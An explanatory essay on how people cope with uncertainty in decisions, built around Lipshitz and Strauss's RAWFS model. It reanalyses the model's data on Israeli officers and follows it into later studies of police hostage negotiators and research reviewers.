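# Coping with Uncertainty in Decisions: Reducing, Acknowledging and Suppressing It, and How Tolerance Differs Between People

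## What does uncertainty mean for someone who has to act?

People cope with uncertainty when they have to decide before they know enough. A doctor may have to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis, and a company may have to fix a launch date without knowing what its rival will do. Either can try to learn more, prepare for several outcomes, or act as if they knew. Psychologists, economists and philosophers all study the problem, but they mean different things by "uncertainty". In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) proposed a definition meant for people at work and used it to analyse Israeli officers' accounts of their own decisions. Their definition differs considerably from the one in decision theory, the formal study of choice.

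On 21 February 1973 a Libyan airliner flying from Benghazi to Cairo strayed off course into the Israeli-occupied Sinai peninsula, and General Motti Hod of the Israeli air force had to decide how to respond. A chapter by Lee Roy Beach and Raanan Lipshitz in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) compares the public record with the general's account. Israeli intelligence had warned of a plot to hijack a plane and blow it up over a city or a military site. The airliner had passed over sensitive Egyptian positions, and Egypt's air defences had not reacted. Two Israeli fighters identified it as a Boeing 727, failed to reach it by radio, and signalled by hand that it should land at the Refidim air base. It lowered its wheels and approached the runway, then raised them again and turned west. The fighter pilots could see no passengers because every window shade was down.

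All this took a few minutes. After warning shots and a telephone call to the chief of staff, Hod ordered the fighters to force the plane down. It slid into a sand dune, and nearly all 113 people aboard died. The flight recorder later showed that the French captain had been lost and had mistaken Refidim for Cairo and the Israeli fighters for Egyptian ones.

### A doubt that holds up action

Lipshitz and Strauss define uncertainty in the context of action as "a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action". Hod's account fits this well. While he could not tell whether the plane was a lost airliner or a flying bomb, his pilots signalled and fired across its path. Once he felt sure, he gave the order to fire at the wings.

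The first of the definition's three features is that uncertainty is subjective, so two people in the same situation may have different doubts, or one may have none. By Hod's reconstruction, the Libyan co-pilot told the others to land, while the captain and flight engineer saw friendly fighters and told him there was no problem. Uncertainty is therefore different from ignorance. The captain was badly mistaken about where he was, and the sight of the fighters reassured him. Hod was also mistaken and, by his own account, certain. Because the definition covers only felt doubt, it does not register errors like these, and a study reporting that someone's uncertainty fell does not thereby show that they were less mistaken.

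The definition is also inclusive, so doubts about what the aircraft was, what its captain intended and what a shot at the wing tip would do all count equally. Earlier writers had mostly named one kind of doubt each, which caused confusion. Lipshitz and Strauss collected fourteen definitions of uncertainty and related terms from the decision literature of 1960 to 1990. They found "risk" defined in several incompatible ways, some of which were identical to other definitions of "uncertainty".

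The third and least conventional feature of the definition is that a doubt counts only if it affects action, for example by causing hesitation, indecision or procrastination. A passing worry that changes neither what Hod does nor when he does it does not count. Lipshitz and Strauss find precedents in the American philosophers John Dewey, who held that problem-solving starts when doubt interrupts routine action, and Charles Peirce, who regarded a belief as something a person is prepared to act on. The definition fits awkwardly with gambling, which Lipshitz and Strauss count among the ways of coping, because some people who feel a doubt gamble without delay. It makes most sense if it covers doubts that would delay a person who did nothing about them.

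Lipshitz and Strauss admit a larger drawback, which is that they have replaced one unspecified concept (uncertainty) with another (doubt). To remedy this, they ask what each doubt is about and what causes it.

### What the doubt is about, and what causes it

A doubt can concern outcomes, the situation or the alternatives. Lipshitz and Strauss derive this list largely from the organisation theorist James March, who contrasted two ways of deciding. In consequential action, people ask what their options are, what consequences each would have, and how well those consequences fit their values. In obligatory action, they ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of people they are, and what is appropriate for them in that situation. Doubt about outcomes stalls consequential action, doubt about the situation stalls obligatory action, and doubt about the alternatives can stall either. Hod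 spent his few minutes almost entirely on the situation. Once he had decided that the plane's crew had something to hide, he thought the response followed from that.

The most familiar cause of uncertainty is incomplete information. Nobody could tell Hod who was in the cockpit, the radio was silent, and Cairo did not answer on the emergency channels. The second cause is inadequate understanding, where a person has plenty of facts but cannot decide what they mean. The lowered wheels suggested that the captain had understood the order to land. When he pulled up and circled, the Israelis first supposed that he wanted a better approach, and then that he was trying to escape. More facts do not necessarily resolve this kind of doubt, and in Hod's case each new one strengthened the wrong interpretation.

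The third cause, which Lipshitz and Strauss call conflict, is that the decision maker cannot tell the alternatives apart. Hod's account has no example of this because he describes only one course of action. But suppose the airliner had agreed to follow the fighters, and two air bases were equally close, with equally good runways. A controller who knew everything relevant about both might still lose time choosing between them.

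Lipshitz and Strauss studied which doubts people meet in practice by asking 102 students at the Israel Defense Forces' staff college, most of them officers between captain and lieutenant colonel, to describe a decision under uncertainty from their own experience. The instructions did not define "uncertainty". The reports contained 122 instances of it, which are grouped by cause below.

| Cause of the doubt | Forms it took | Instances |
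|---|---|---|
| Inadequate understanding | Signals with several meanings; a novel situation; a fast-changing one | 54 |
| Incomplete information | Information wholly missing, partly missing or unreliable | 36 |
| Conflict between alternatives | Equally attractive options; incompatible demands of a role | 32 |

Missing or unreliable information therefore accounts for 30 per cent of the instances, a low figure given how much advice about uncertainty amounts to "find out more". The paper's discussion gives about 21 per cent, which does not match its counts. The officers doubted what their situation was or what their role required in about two-thirds of the instances, and they doubted outcomes in the remaining third.

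These numbers reflect what one group of officers understood by "uncertainty". They cannot show how often each doubt arises, because each officer chose which case to describe. The scheme also did not fit the cases neatly. When Lipshitz and Strauss coded the reports, they replaced "alternatives" with "role" in the list of things a doubt can be about, and they counted conflicts between equally attractive options under outcomes. The three causes fit the cases better.

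### Risk, ambiguity and two equal options

In decision theory, a choice is made under risk when the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities, "or at least deems suitable to act as if she knew" them, as Stefánsson puts it in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. It is made under ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* illustrates the difference with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A bet on drawing red is risky with the first urn and ambiguous with the second. Ellsberg reported that most people would rather bet on the first.

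In *Decision Theory*, Thoma mentions a narrower sense of "ambiguity", for cases where a person can give probabilities to some possible states of the world but not others. The economist Frank Knight had earlier called the two conditions measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty, and thought the unmeasurable kind was typical of unique events and once-and-for-all decisions. Hod's problem looks like one of those, because there was no record of how often silent airliners with drawn shades turn out to be hostile. Followers of the mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage would answer that Hod still had a probability, whether or not he stated it, and that an observer could work it out from the bets he would accept, if those bets were consistent.

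Probabilities matter to the theory because they go into a sum. The expected value of an option is the total of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For a lottery ticket with one chance in 10,000 of winning $1,000:

0.0001 × $1,000 + 0.9999 × $0 = $0.10

Expected utility is the same sum, but with each payoff measured by its worth to the person instead of in money. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

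In the example of the two air bases, the controller knows exactly what each choice will bring, so there is neither risk nor ambiguity. If landing at either base is worth 100, both choices have an expected utility of 1 × 100 = 100. By the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a person whose preferences follow expected utility is then indifferent, and either choice is correct. By Lipshitz and Strauss's definition, the controller is still uncertain for as long as they hesitate, because the definition concerns what delays a person, and a tie between two well-understood options can do that.

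The evidence that such conflict commonly delays decisions has weakened. *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) reported several studies in which people were more likely to put off a decision when the choice was harder, for instance after the experimenters had added or improved an option. A theory in which people take the highest-valued option does not predict this. But *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) cast doubt on the effect with 40 direct and conceptual replications involving a total of 26,703 participants. The officers remembered being torn between options, but it would be rash to infer that equal options usually cause delay.

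### Reduce, quantify, plug in

Decision theory also prescribes a method, which Lipshitz and Strauss call RQP: Reduce uncertainty by searching thoroughly for information, Quantify what remains, and Plug the result into a formal model that selects a course of action. For Hod this would have meant trying every channel to Cairo, estimating the probability that the plane was hostile, assigning a value to each possible result of forcing it down or letting it go, and taking the action with the higher expected utility. Lipshitz and Strauss grant that building a suitable model and interpreting its output takes judgement and even artistry.

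They object first that the information is often unavailable, or so ambiguous and misleading that it is worthless. They also cite research that found that gathering more information does not improve decisions when the environment is very uncertain. Quantifying uncertainty is harder still. For many practical questions, nobody knows how to calculate a probability. People also differ widely in the numbers they attach to words such as "likely", and in one experiment using numerical estimates made decisions worse. Managers tend to avoid such numbers, and none of the officers' reports showed anyone using them.

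Beach and Lipshitz, in the volume by Klein and colleagues, criticise the final step. An expected value is an average over many plays, but someone who decides once gets only one of the outcomes. They describe an experiment by Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar in which people chose between gambles such as a 99 per cent chance of $100 (expected value $99) and a 50 per cent chance of $250 (expected value $125). The gamble with the higher expected value was chosen by 71 per cent of people when they would play it ten times, compared with about 57 per cent when they would play it once. Beach and Lipshitz add that a gambler waits for the wheel to stop, whereas people at work can usually intervene. Hod, for example, could signal, warn and signal again, and each step changed what might happen next.

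These objections are not equally strong. The fact that managers and officers don't calculate doesn't prove that they shouldn't. Thoma points out that expected utility theory could work well as a standard for judging whether a choice was rational but badly as a procedure for making one. Shortage of time and information is mainly an objection to the procedure. The lack of any sound basis for a probability is a more serious objection, because the standard needs numbers too. Hod's case also counts against deciding without probabilities. He stopped considering the possibility that the crew was lost, and having to give even a rough probability for it might have kept it in his mind.

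Lipshitz and Strauss worked in naturalistic decision making, a field that studies how people with relevant experience decide under real working conditions. It took shape at a 1989 workshop in Dayton, Ohio, sponsored by the US Army Research Institute. Its founders thought laboratory research had relied too heavily on college students solving unfamiliar problems for small stakes. Real decisions tend to involve unclear goals, changing information and little time, and people handle them differently depending on what they know. Gary Klein found that fire commanders put most of their effort into recognising what kind of fire they face. They then think of one plausible action, imagine how it would unfold, and carry it out if they see nothing wrong. In another naturalistic study, experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care recognised life-threatening infections 24 to 48 hours before laboratory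 tests could confirm them.

Experience does not always help. In the opening chapter of the same book, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly accept that a formula typically does much better than an expert at combining a large amount of data into a prediction. The field also has less evidence than its ambitions require. *Taking Stock of Naturalistic Decision Making* (2001), its own review after a decade, listed the quantity and rigour of its empirical research among the things to improve. Much of that evidence comes from people describing their own decisions afterwards, as Hod did when he said he would act precisely the same way again. Lipshitz and Strauss accept that the officers' reports are not an exact record of what happened, and treat them as evidence of how the officers understood what they had done.

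## How did Lipshitz and Strauss classify the ways of coping?

The officers also reported what they did about their doubts. To classify these responses, Lipshitz and Strauss started with three strategies from earlier research on managers, organisations and aircrews: reducing uncertainty, acknowledging it and suppressing it. A strategy is a broad way of coping, which people carry out through specific acts called tactics, such as asking for advice. The officers' tactics did not fit neatly under the three strategies, and Lipshitz and Strauss ended up with five strategies.

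### Three strategies from earlier research

The obvious response to uncertainty is to reduce it, either by collecting information before deciding or by delaying the decision until information arrives. If no information is available, people can extrapolate from what they already know. A company can project past sales forward, and a commander can imagine how an attack would unfold. Lipshitz and Strauss also include shortening the time horizon, since next week is easier to predict than next year. People can also reduce uncertainty by controlling its source. The organisation theorist James Thompson described how organisations use standard procedures to make their own operations predictable, and takeovers or long-term contracts to make their surroundings predictable. For example, a manufacturer with a fixed-price contract for steel does not need to forecast the price.

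Acknowledgement suits doubts that people cannot remove, or could remove only with too much effort or expense. One form is to take the uncertainty into account when choosing. Expected utility is the most elaborate way to do this, but some simpler rules need no probabilities. Maxmin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. An even simpler rule is to avoid options with unknown probabilities, as most people did with Ellsberg's urns. The other form is to prepare for trouble. A factory can keep spare stock in case deliveries fail, and an electricity company can choose a plan that is cheap to change.

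Suppression includes denial, in which people ignore or distort unwelcome information, and rationalisation, in which they go through the motions of dealing with uncertainty. Lipshitz and Strauss illustrate rationalisation with an essay by the economist Ely Devons about Britain's National Coal Board. Devons wondered why the Board published so many statistics every year to support its plans when they did so little to reduce uncertainty. He suspected that the Board could not admit, even to itself, that it had no rational basis for its decisions, and that the statistics served the same purpose as magic and divination in other societies. Lipshitz and Strauss also see some value in suppression, citing several writers, Lipshitz among them, who argued that it saves people from paralysis when they can neither reduce their uncertainty nor prepare for it.

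People can also combine strategies. In a 1987 study by Marvin Cohen and colleagues, fighter pilots assumed the worst when their sensors confirmed a threat but could not classify it, reasoning that it was probably a new system and so more dangerous than the known ones. When the sensors could not confirm any threat, pilots tended to assume there was none, because evasive action would almost certainly expose them to other, known threats. This assumption let them act, but they might still speed up a little for some protection in case it was wrong.

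### Twelve tactics and 122 doubts

The officers wrote their reports as coursework for a class on decision-making, before the class began, so that its concepts would not influence what they wrote. Lipshitz and Strauss built their coding scheme of twelve tactics from the earlier research and 25 preliminary cases, which they left out of the final analysis. They define the tactics in general terms, so the table below illustrates each with an invented case: an officer leading a convoy does not know whether the bridge ahead will bear its weight. The last column shows how many instances of each tactic they counted.

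| Tactic | What the convoy's officer might do | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduction** | | **57** |
| Collect information | Send engineers to inspect the bridge | 14 |
| Delay action | Wait for an inspection report due in the morning | not listed |
| Solicit advice | Ask a more experienced officer | 10 |
| Follow rules or norms | Apply the standing limit on vehicle weight | 6 |
| Assumption-based reasoning | Assume that it will hold because farm lorries use it, and drop the assumption if cracks appear | 27 |
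| **Acknowledgement** | | **51** |
| Preempt | Post a recovery vehicle on the bank in case a truck falls through | 26 |
| Improve readiness | Leave some troops unassigned for whatever may go wrong | 1 |
| Avoid irreversible action | Send one light vehicle first, so that the rest can still turn back | 1 |
| Weigh pros and cons | Compare the bridge with a slower ford downstream | 23 |
| **Suppression** | | **14** |
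| Ignore uncertainty | Drive across as if the bridge were sound | 9 |
| Rely on intuition | Cross on a hunch | 3 |
| Gamble | Toss a coin between bridge and ford | 2 |

Reduction makes up 46.8 per cent of the instances by the paper's rounding, acknowledgement 41.8 per cent and suppression 11.5 per cent. Three tactics (assumption-based reasoning, preempting and weighing pros and cons) account for more than 60 per cent of the total. The officers often prepared for a particular mishap but hardly ever reported building a general ability to cope with surprises. Armies may do this so routinely that an officer would not think of it as part of a decision. The paper's results have no row for delay, which is odd because Lipshitz and Strauss define uncertainty as a doubt that blocks or delays action.

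The count for suppression is probably too low. Lipshitz and Strauss suggest that officers may have been reluctant to report tactics that look bad, and the officers were writing for their instructor at a staff college. Suppression is also hard to recognise, because a person who ignores a doubt may behave in the same way as one who has become certain. A reader can tell them apart only if the officer admits to having had the doubt.

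Strauss coded every report, and a second judge, who did not know the research questions, independently coded 40 chosen at random. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for complete agreement), was .83 for the type of doubt and .93 for the tactic. In an earlier trial, five judges with about two hours' training coded five other cases and agreed at least as well on the doubts and nearly as well or better on the tactics. This high agreement shows that people can learn to apply the categories consistently, but not that the officers did what the reports described.

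The number of reports is unclear. The paper gives it as 102, but also states that 102 cases contained one instance of coping and ten contained two, which makes 112 cases and 122 instances. The results also give 122 instances, and an earlier conference paper, *How decision-makers cope with uncertainty* (Lipshitz and Strauss, 1996), reported 112 cases. The later paper does not explain how 102 students could have produced 112 cases.

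When an officer used several tactics to deal with the same doubt, Lipshitz and Strauss counted only the first, because using one tactic may affect the choice of the next. This affected fewer than 20 cases, but it probably undercounts tactics that people turn to after something else has failed.

### Why three strategies became five

Assumption-based reasoning was the most common tactic and the hardest to classify. Lipshitz and Strauss took the idea from Marvin Cohen, one of the researchers behind the study of fighter pilots. Cohen (1989), in *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning*, argued that decision aids should help people extend their knowledge to new situations and adopt, use and revise assumptions as they do so. Lipshitz and Strauss defined the tactic as building a mental model of the situation from beliefs that go beyond what is firmly known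 but are constrained by it. The person must be ready to give up these beliefs if they conflict with new evidence or with reasoning based on other assumptions.

It is debatable whether making such an assumption reduces uncertainty. The convoy's officer stops hesitating after assuming that the bridge will hold, so uncertainty has fallen if it is defined as felt doubt. But the officer knows nothing new about the bridge. Lipshitz and Strauss list the tactic under reduction, but add in a footnote that it can count as acknowledgement if the person knows that they are filling a gap and reasons critically and expertly. Later in the paper they describe it as an offshoot of acknowledgement. Under the footnote, the classification depends on the person's state of mind, which can change and which a written report may not reveal. General Hod first inferred from the plane's behaviour that its crew had something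 to hide, but by the time he gave the order he was treating this as a fact. When a person is no longer ready to give up an assumption, relying on it is hard to distinguish from suppression.

The data don't show whether reduction or acknowledgement was more common, because the answer depends on how assumption-based reasoning is classified. If it is counted as reduction, there were 57 instances of reduction and 51 of acknowledgement, but if it is counted as acknowledgement, the totals are 30 and 78.

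Lipshitz and Strauss dealt with this by making assumption-based reasoning a strategy of its own. They also split what was left of acknowledgement. Weighing pros and cons means comparing two or more options, whereas the other three tactics protect a single course of action against things that might go wrong. They called the protective group forestalling. The result was five strategies:

- reduction, now without assumption-based reasoning (30 instances)
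- assumption-based reasoning (27)
- weighing pros and cons (23)
- forestalling (28)
- suppression (14)

The initials spell RAWFS, the name of the model. Lipshitz and Strauss use "hedging" instead of "forestalling" in their abstract, a word that means much the same but does not fit the acronym.

The three-part version has remained in use. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in Research Synthesis* (2019) used this version to describe interviewees' analytical decisions, and classified assumption-based reasoning as a form of reduction. Figures for "reduction" are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies put assumption-based reasoning in the same category.

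### Do people match the strategy to the doubt?

Earlier research on organisations suggested that different kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. For example, it found that comprehensive decision-making suits stable, simple environments, while quick, flexible responses suit complex, changing ones. Lipshitz and Strauss wanted to know whether individuals adapt similarly, so they cross-tabulated the five strategies with the three causes of doubt. The percentages in the table below are shares of each column.

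| Strategy | Incomplete information | Inadequate understanding | Conflict between alternatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 7 (19%) | 20 (37%) | 3 (9%) | 30 (25%) |
| Assumption-based reasoning | 12 (33%) | 13 (24%) | 2 (6%) | 27 (22%) |
| Forestalling | 8 (22%) | 13 (24%) | 7 (22%) | 28 (23%) |
| Weighing pros and cons | 4 (11%) | 4 (7%) | 15 (47%) | 23 (19%) |
| Suppression | 5 (14%) | 4 (7%) | 5 (16%) | 14 (11%) |
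| Total | 36 | 54 | 32 | 122 |

Lipshitz and Strauss concluded that people choose a strategy according to the cause of their uncertainty. Officers mostly tried to reduce their uncertainty when they did not understand the situation, made assumptions when they lacked information, and weighed pros and cons when they were torn between alternatives. Forestalling was about equally common with all three causes, so Lipshitz and Strauss described it as a back-up. Suppression was uncommon with all of them.

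The published table wrongly gives the proportion of assumption-based reasoning under inadequate understanding as .04. The printed counts are 13 out of 54, which is .24. Officers who did not understand their situation made assumptions exactly as often as they forestalled, but the error makes it look as if officers made assumptions almost only when information was missing.

To test whether strategy and cause were related, Lipshitz and Strauss used chi-square, which measures how far a table's counts are from those one would expect if there were no relationship. The expected count for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the overall total. For weighing pros and cons under conflict, it is 23 × 32 / 122 = 6.03. The actual count was 15, so this cell contributes

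(15 − 6.03)² / 6.03 = 13.3

The total for all 15 cells is 32.3. With 8 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the size of the table, chance alone would produce a total this large less than one time in a thousand. This is good evidence that strategy and cause were related in some way.

That does not establish all three matches. The first row below repeats the published test, and the others are recalculated from the printed counts.

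| Comparison | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strategies, all causes | 32.3 | 8 | below .001 |
| The same without weighing pros and cons | 11.4 | 6 | .08 |
| All strategies, incomplete information against inadequate understanding | 4.2 | 4 | .38 |
| Reduction against assumption-based reasoning, all causes | 2.9 | 2 | .24 |
| Forestalling against weighing pros and cons, all causes | 8.6 | 2 | .01 |

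Weighing pros and cons accounts for 18.2 of the original 32.3. Without it, chance would produce a pattern as strong as the remaining one about one time in twelve. A strong result alone would not justify dropping a row, but the coding scheme gives an independent reason to treat this one separately. It defines weighing as choosing among alternatives by their gains and losses, and conflict as doubt between alternatives that are hard to tell apart. An officer who describes such a choice has already described much of the tactic. The association is real, but the definitions account for much of it.

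The other two matches depend on the difference between incomplete information and inadequate understanding. The officers reduced uncertainty more often when they failed to understand the situation than when they lacked information (37 per cent against 19), and made assumptions more often when they lacked information (33 against 24). But the overall difference in strategies between these two kinds of doubt could easily be due to chance. A study of this size could also easily miss a moderate difference, so the matches may still exist. The safest conclusion is that officers who had to choose between known options behaved differently from those who did not know what was going on.

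The last two rows of the table concern the move from three strategies to five. Lipshitz and Strauss took the different patterns of use as a sign that the five strategies are psychologically distinct, but warned that some counts were very small. The counts support separating forestalling from weighing pros and cons, though again largely because weighing is associated with conflict. They give little reason to separate assumption-based reasoning from the rest of reduction, so that split rests mainly on the conceptual argument. That argument is reasonable, because asking an engineer about a bridge is clearly different from assuming that the bridge is sound.

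All these p-values are approximate because several expected counts are small. They are also calculated as if the 122 instances were independent, although ten reports supplied two each.

To examine how officers weighed pros and cons, Lipshitz and Strauss counted the advantages and disadvantages of each option, including uncertainty as a disadvantage if the officer had mentioned it as one. In 20 instances the officer chose one of the original options, and in 15 of these the chosen option had more advantages or fewer disadvantages than the ones rejected. In the other five, the officers said they had decided to take a risk or to go ahead no matter what. In another five instances, the officer devised a new option after the original ones had turned out to have only disadvantages or an equal mix of good and bad. The paper gives the total first as 30 and then as 25, and neither matches the 15 cases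 of weighing under conflict in its table. The counts also call for caution because people tend to remember more reasons for the option they took.

### The RAWFS sequence

Lipshitz and Strauss then arranged the strategies into a sequence, which is the RAWFS model proper. It runs as follows.

1. The person tries to make sense of the situation. If this succeeds, they consider possible actions one at a time until they find one that is good enough. If there is time, they imagine carrying it out before they act.
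2. If they cannot make sense of the situation, they experience inadequate understanding. They respond with reduction or forestalling.
3. If the information they need is unavailable, they experience a lack of information, and turn to assumption-based reasoning or forestalling.
4. If they arrive at two or more options that are good enough, they experience conflict. They weigh the pros and cons, or forestall.
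5. If they cannot find a single good enough option, or cannot separate the ones they have, they suppress the uncertainty, forestall, or devise a new option.

The convoy's officer might first fail to understand why the map shows no bridge where one plainly stands, and send a scout to ask in the nearest village. When the scout finds nobody, the officer assumes from the tyre tracks that lorries use the bridge, which makes crossing it a reasonable option. The officer then compares the bridge with the ford. If they still look equally good, the officer may drive onto the bridge and stop thinking about the risk. At any of these points, the officer could instead have sent for a recovery vehicle.

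People do not have to go through every step. Someone who sees the problem from the start as a choice between two equal options begins at step 4. Someone who understands the risk well can also forestall without using the other strategies, as a firm does when it insures against a loss it can predict fairly accurately.

The sequence in the RAWFS model explains why officers rarely tried to reduce doubts that came from incomplete information, though gathering information would seem the natural remedy. They tried in only seven of the 36 cases. In the model, people come to feel that they lack information only after they have found that they cannot get it, so it makes sense that they would then do something else. But if so, the cause of the doubt and the response to it are not fully separate, because whether a report counts as a case of incomplete information depends partly on whether the officer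 had already looked for information and failed to find it.

Most of the steps come from earlier models. The first follows Gary Klein's account of fire commanders. The fourth draws on Lee Roy Beach's image theory, in which people screen options one by one and compare only those that pass. The step from missing information to assumptions agrees with work by Cohen and his colleagues. Cohen and Freeman (1996), in *Thinking Naturally about Uncertainty*, object to Bayesian models, which represent doubts as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. They argue that such models require precise assessments of every part of the problem at the outset and discourage people from developing their understanding of it. RAWFS allows that development, because the person's idea of what is wrong can change from one step to the next.

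Lipshitz and Strauss see the agreement between their results and these models as a kind of validation. This support is weak because they built the sequence to fit both the results and the models. Forestalling is also available at nearly every point where something goes wrong, so no pattern in its use could contradict the model.

The officers' reports cannot be used to test the order. The published results pair each doubt with one tactic, so they do not show what came before or after it. The cases in which an officer used two or three tactics would have been the most useful evidence, but the analysis kept only the first tactic from each. Taken literally, the data conflict with the idea that suppression is a last resort, because in all 14 instances it was the first tactic the officer reported using against that doubt. Those officers may have tried other things and left them out, but there is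 no way to tell from the reports. Lipshitz and Strauss base the claim on earlier theories, the rarity of suppression, and its fairly even spread across the three causes of doubt.

Lipshitz and Strauss themselves called RAWFS a hypothesis, for several reasons. Their results did not concern the order in which people use the strategies. The sample was fairly small and unrepresentative and came from a single population, and the officers' accounts relied on memory. None of the officers described being at a complete loss, and Lipshitz and Strauss suspected that suppression is much more common among people who are. They recommended testing the model on decisions as people make them. Because such studies are difficult, they suggested using training simulators or small simulated worlds instead.

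Lipshitz and Strauss were bolder about what the model implies about people. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had written in 1988 that people commonly deal with uncertainty by ignoring it completely or by inventing some "higher rationale" to explain it. Lipshitz and Strauss replied that, according to RAWFS, people cope adaptively, choose strategies suited to their limited mental capacity, and resort to suppression only when everything else fails. They also contrasted RAWFS with RQP (reduce, quantify, plug in), pointing out that reduction and weighing pros and cons, the two strategies closest to RQP, account for less than half of the instances. This is correct for the five-part classification, where the share is 43 per cent, but counting assumption-based reasoning as reduction would raise it to 66 per cent. No officer expressed a doubt as a number, which is better evidence that they were not following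 RQP.

Lipshitz and Strauss also held that the way people cope depends mainly on the type of uncertainty, whereas RQP makes it depend on the amount. They recorded only the type, so they could not compare the two. They also did not record how the decisions turned out, which makes the word "adaptively" hard to justify. An officer who assumed a bridge would hold and lost three trucks would appear in the same place in their table as one who made the same assumption and got everyone across.

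## Does the classification hold up in other settings?

Lipshitz and Strauss wanted researchers to test their model on decisions as people made them, preferably in a simulator. The closest thing to such a test took place during a training exercise for British police negotiators. Other researchers have used the categories to sort interviews, and groups studying doctors, data analysts and designers have drawn up their own lists.

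### A hostage exercise

Van den Heuvel, Alison and Power (2014), in a paper also titled *Coping with uncertainty*, filmed an exercise that ran on two consecutive nights. In the scenario, hostage takers held four people on a bus inside a tunnel. Sixteen police officers completing their required training had to resolve the incident. Another police officer and 13 civilians played the hostage takers and hostages. The organisers released information according to a set plan, but let the story change with the officers' decisions.

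The researchers analysed only the meetings between the incident commander, who makes the strategic decisions, and the negotiator coordinator, who advises the commander and deals with the negotiators at the scene. Two of the 16 officers were commanders and three were coordinators, so the results rest mainly on what five people said to each other. For each passage of talk, coders recorded which strategy the officers were using and whether they were assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Two independent raters coded 30 per cent of the material, with a kappa of .696. This is respectable but well below the .93 for tactics in the 1997 study, whose judges worked from written accounts instead of live conversation.

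The table shows how often the officers used each strategy. The totals and the 4 in the execution column are calculated from the published percentages, and the dashes stand for small counts that make up the difference.

| Strategy | Assessment | Planning | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption-based reasoning | 18 | 35 | 4 | 57 |
| Reduction | 27 | 18 | 10 | 55 |
| Weighing pros and cons | – | 18 | – | 25 |
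| Reflection-in-action | 20 | – | – | 23 |
| Forestalling | – | – | 7 | 10 |
| Suppression | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Van den Heuvel and colleagues concluded that the officers used the strategies in broadly the order that RAWFS predicts. Some of this agreement was almost inevitable. The coding instructions defined assessment as forming a picture of what is going on and reduction as seeking further information, so an officer who asks what is going on is doing both. Similarly, people can hardly weigh the pros and cons of possible actions without planning.

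The evidence for the sequence was weaker where the definitions did not already settle the result. Suppression is a last resort in RAWFS, but all three instances of it occurred in the first phase. Reduction was the most common strategy in the last phase, where it took the form of following standard procedures. Three instances are too few to refute the predicted order, and people can restart the sequence with each new doubt, but these results do not support that order.

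Forestalling made up only 6 per cent of the instances, compared with 23 per cent in the 1997 reports. This may be because the police had done much of their preparation earlier. At the start of an incident, the command team draws up plans for every contingency it can foresee, such as evacuating casualties. Making such a plan can count as forestalling, but following it later counts as reduction under the scheme.

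The count for assumption-based reasoning includes imagining how a plan would unfold. Lipshitz and colleagues classified it that way in a 2007 study of firefighters, and the police coders followed them. But in the original sequence, people simulate a plan whenever they have time, even if they fully understand the situation. Some of the 57 instances may therefore be ordinary planning.

### Reflection and repeated search

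Reflection-in-action was an addition to the model. The philosopher Donald Schön used the term for how skilled professionals question and revise their understanding during a task. Coders applied it when officers reviewed what they had done or changed their view of the hostage takers. In one meeting, the commander asked what the police had done for the hostage takers. The coordinator replied that they had swapped negotiators on request and told no lies, and the commander suggested asking for something in return.

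Part of this category is already in RAWFS. The coding guide's examples include an officer who thought the hostage taker was one kind of person and now sees signs that he or she is another. Dropping an assumption when the evidence goes against it is half of Lipshitz and Strauss's definition of assumption-based reasoning. Learning from how the other side reacted to an earlier move is newer. The 1997 analysis could not have detected it, because it recorded only the first response to each doubt.

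The exercise also showed how reduction can stall a decision. In all 18 instances of reduction during planning, the officers searched for information again after forming some options. In one case, the commander asked whether to request the release of all the hostages or just one. The coordinator assumed that the hostage takers would want to keep some as bargaining chips. The commander then asked how the others would feel if only one were released, and the coordinator replied with another assumption, that nobody was likely to be seriously hurt. They kept exchanging questions and assumptions but did not settle on a request, because the information they wanted was not available.

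Van den Heuvel and colleagues called these loops maladaptive because they delayed decisions. When the hostage takers wanted a vehicle, the commander had one prepared without deciding whether to use it, and the researchers judged this delay less harshly, counting it as forestalling. The distinction is sensible, since preparing the vehicle gave the commander a new option and repeating the questions did not. However, the exercise cannot show that the loops did any harm, because the researchers did not assess how well the teams performed and both teams ended the incident peacefully within the four hours allowed. Experiments are better suited to measuring excessive search, because the experimenter can know what another piece of information is worth.

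### Eleven evidence reviewers

*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in Research Synthesis* concerns people with more time to think. Alex Kale, Matthew Kay and Jessica Hullman interviewed 11 researchers who review and combine studies for the US Navy, a university medical centre and a Veterans' Affairs hospital. Their reviews inform decisions such as how to train pilots and how to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. A reviewer must make many choices that could affect the result, including which studies to count and how to group them.

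The interviews yielded 480 such decisions. Kale, Kay and Hullman classified 297 (61.9 per cent) as reducing uncertainty, 139 (29.0 per cent) as acknowledging it and 44 (9.2 per cent) as suppressing it. Kale conducted and coded all the interviews, and the other two commented on the scheme, so agreement with a second coder was not measured.

The mix of coping strategies changed as a review went on. Reviewers acknowledged uncertainty in half of their decisions about the review's question and objectives, but in only 20 per cent during data collection and 17 per cent during meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies. The share rose to about a third when they communicated their findings, often because they added caveats about problems they could not fix. They also acknowledged uncertainty more often in decisions about organising and discussing the work (39 per cent)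 than in decisions that directly affected the content of the written findings (22 per cent).

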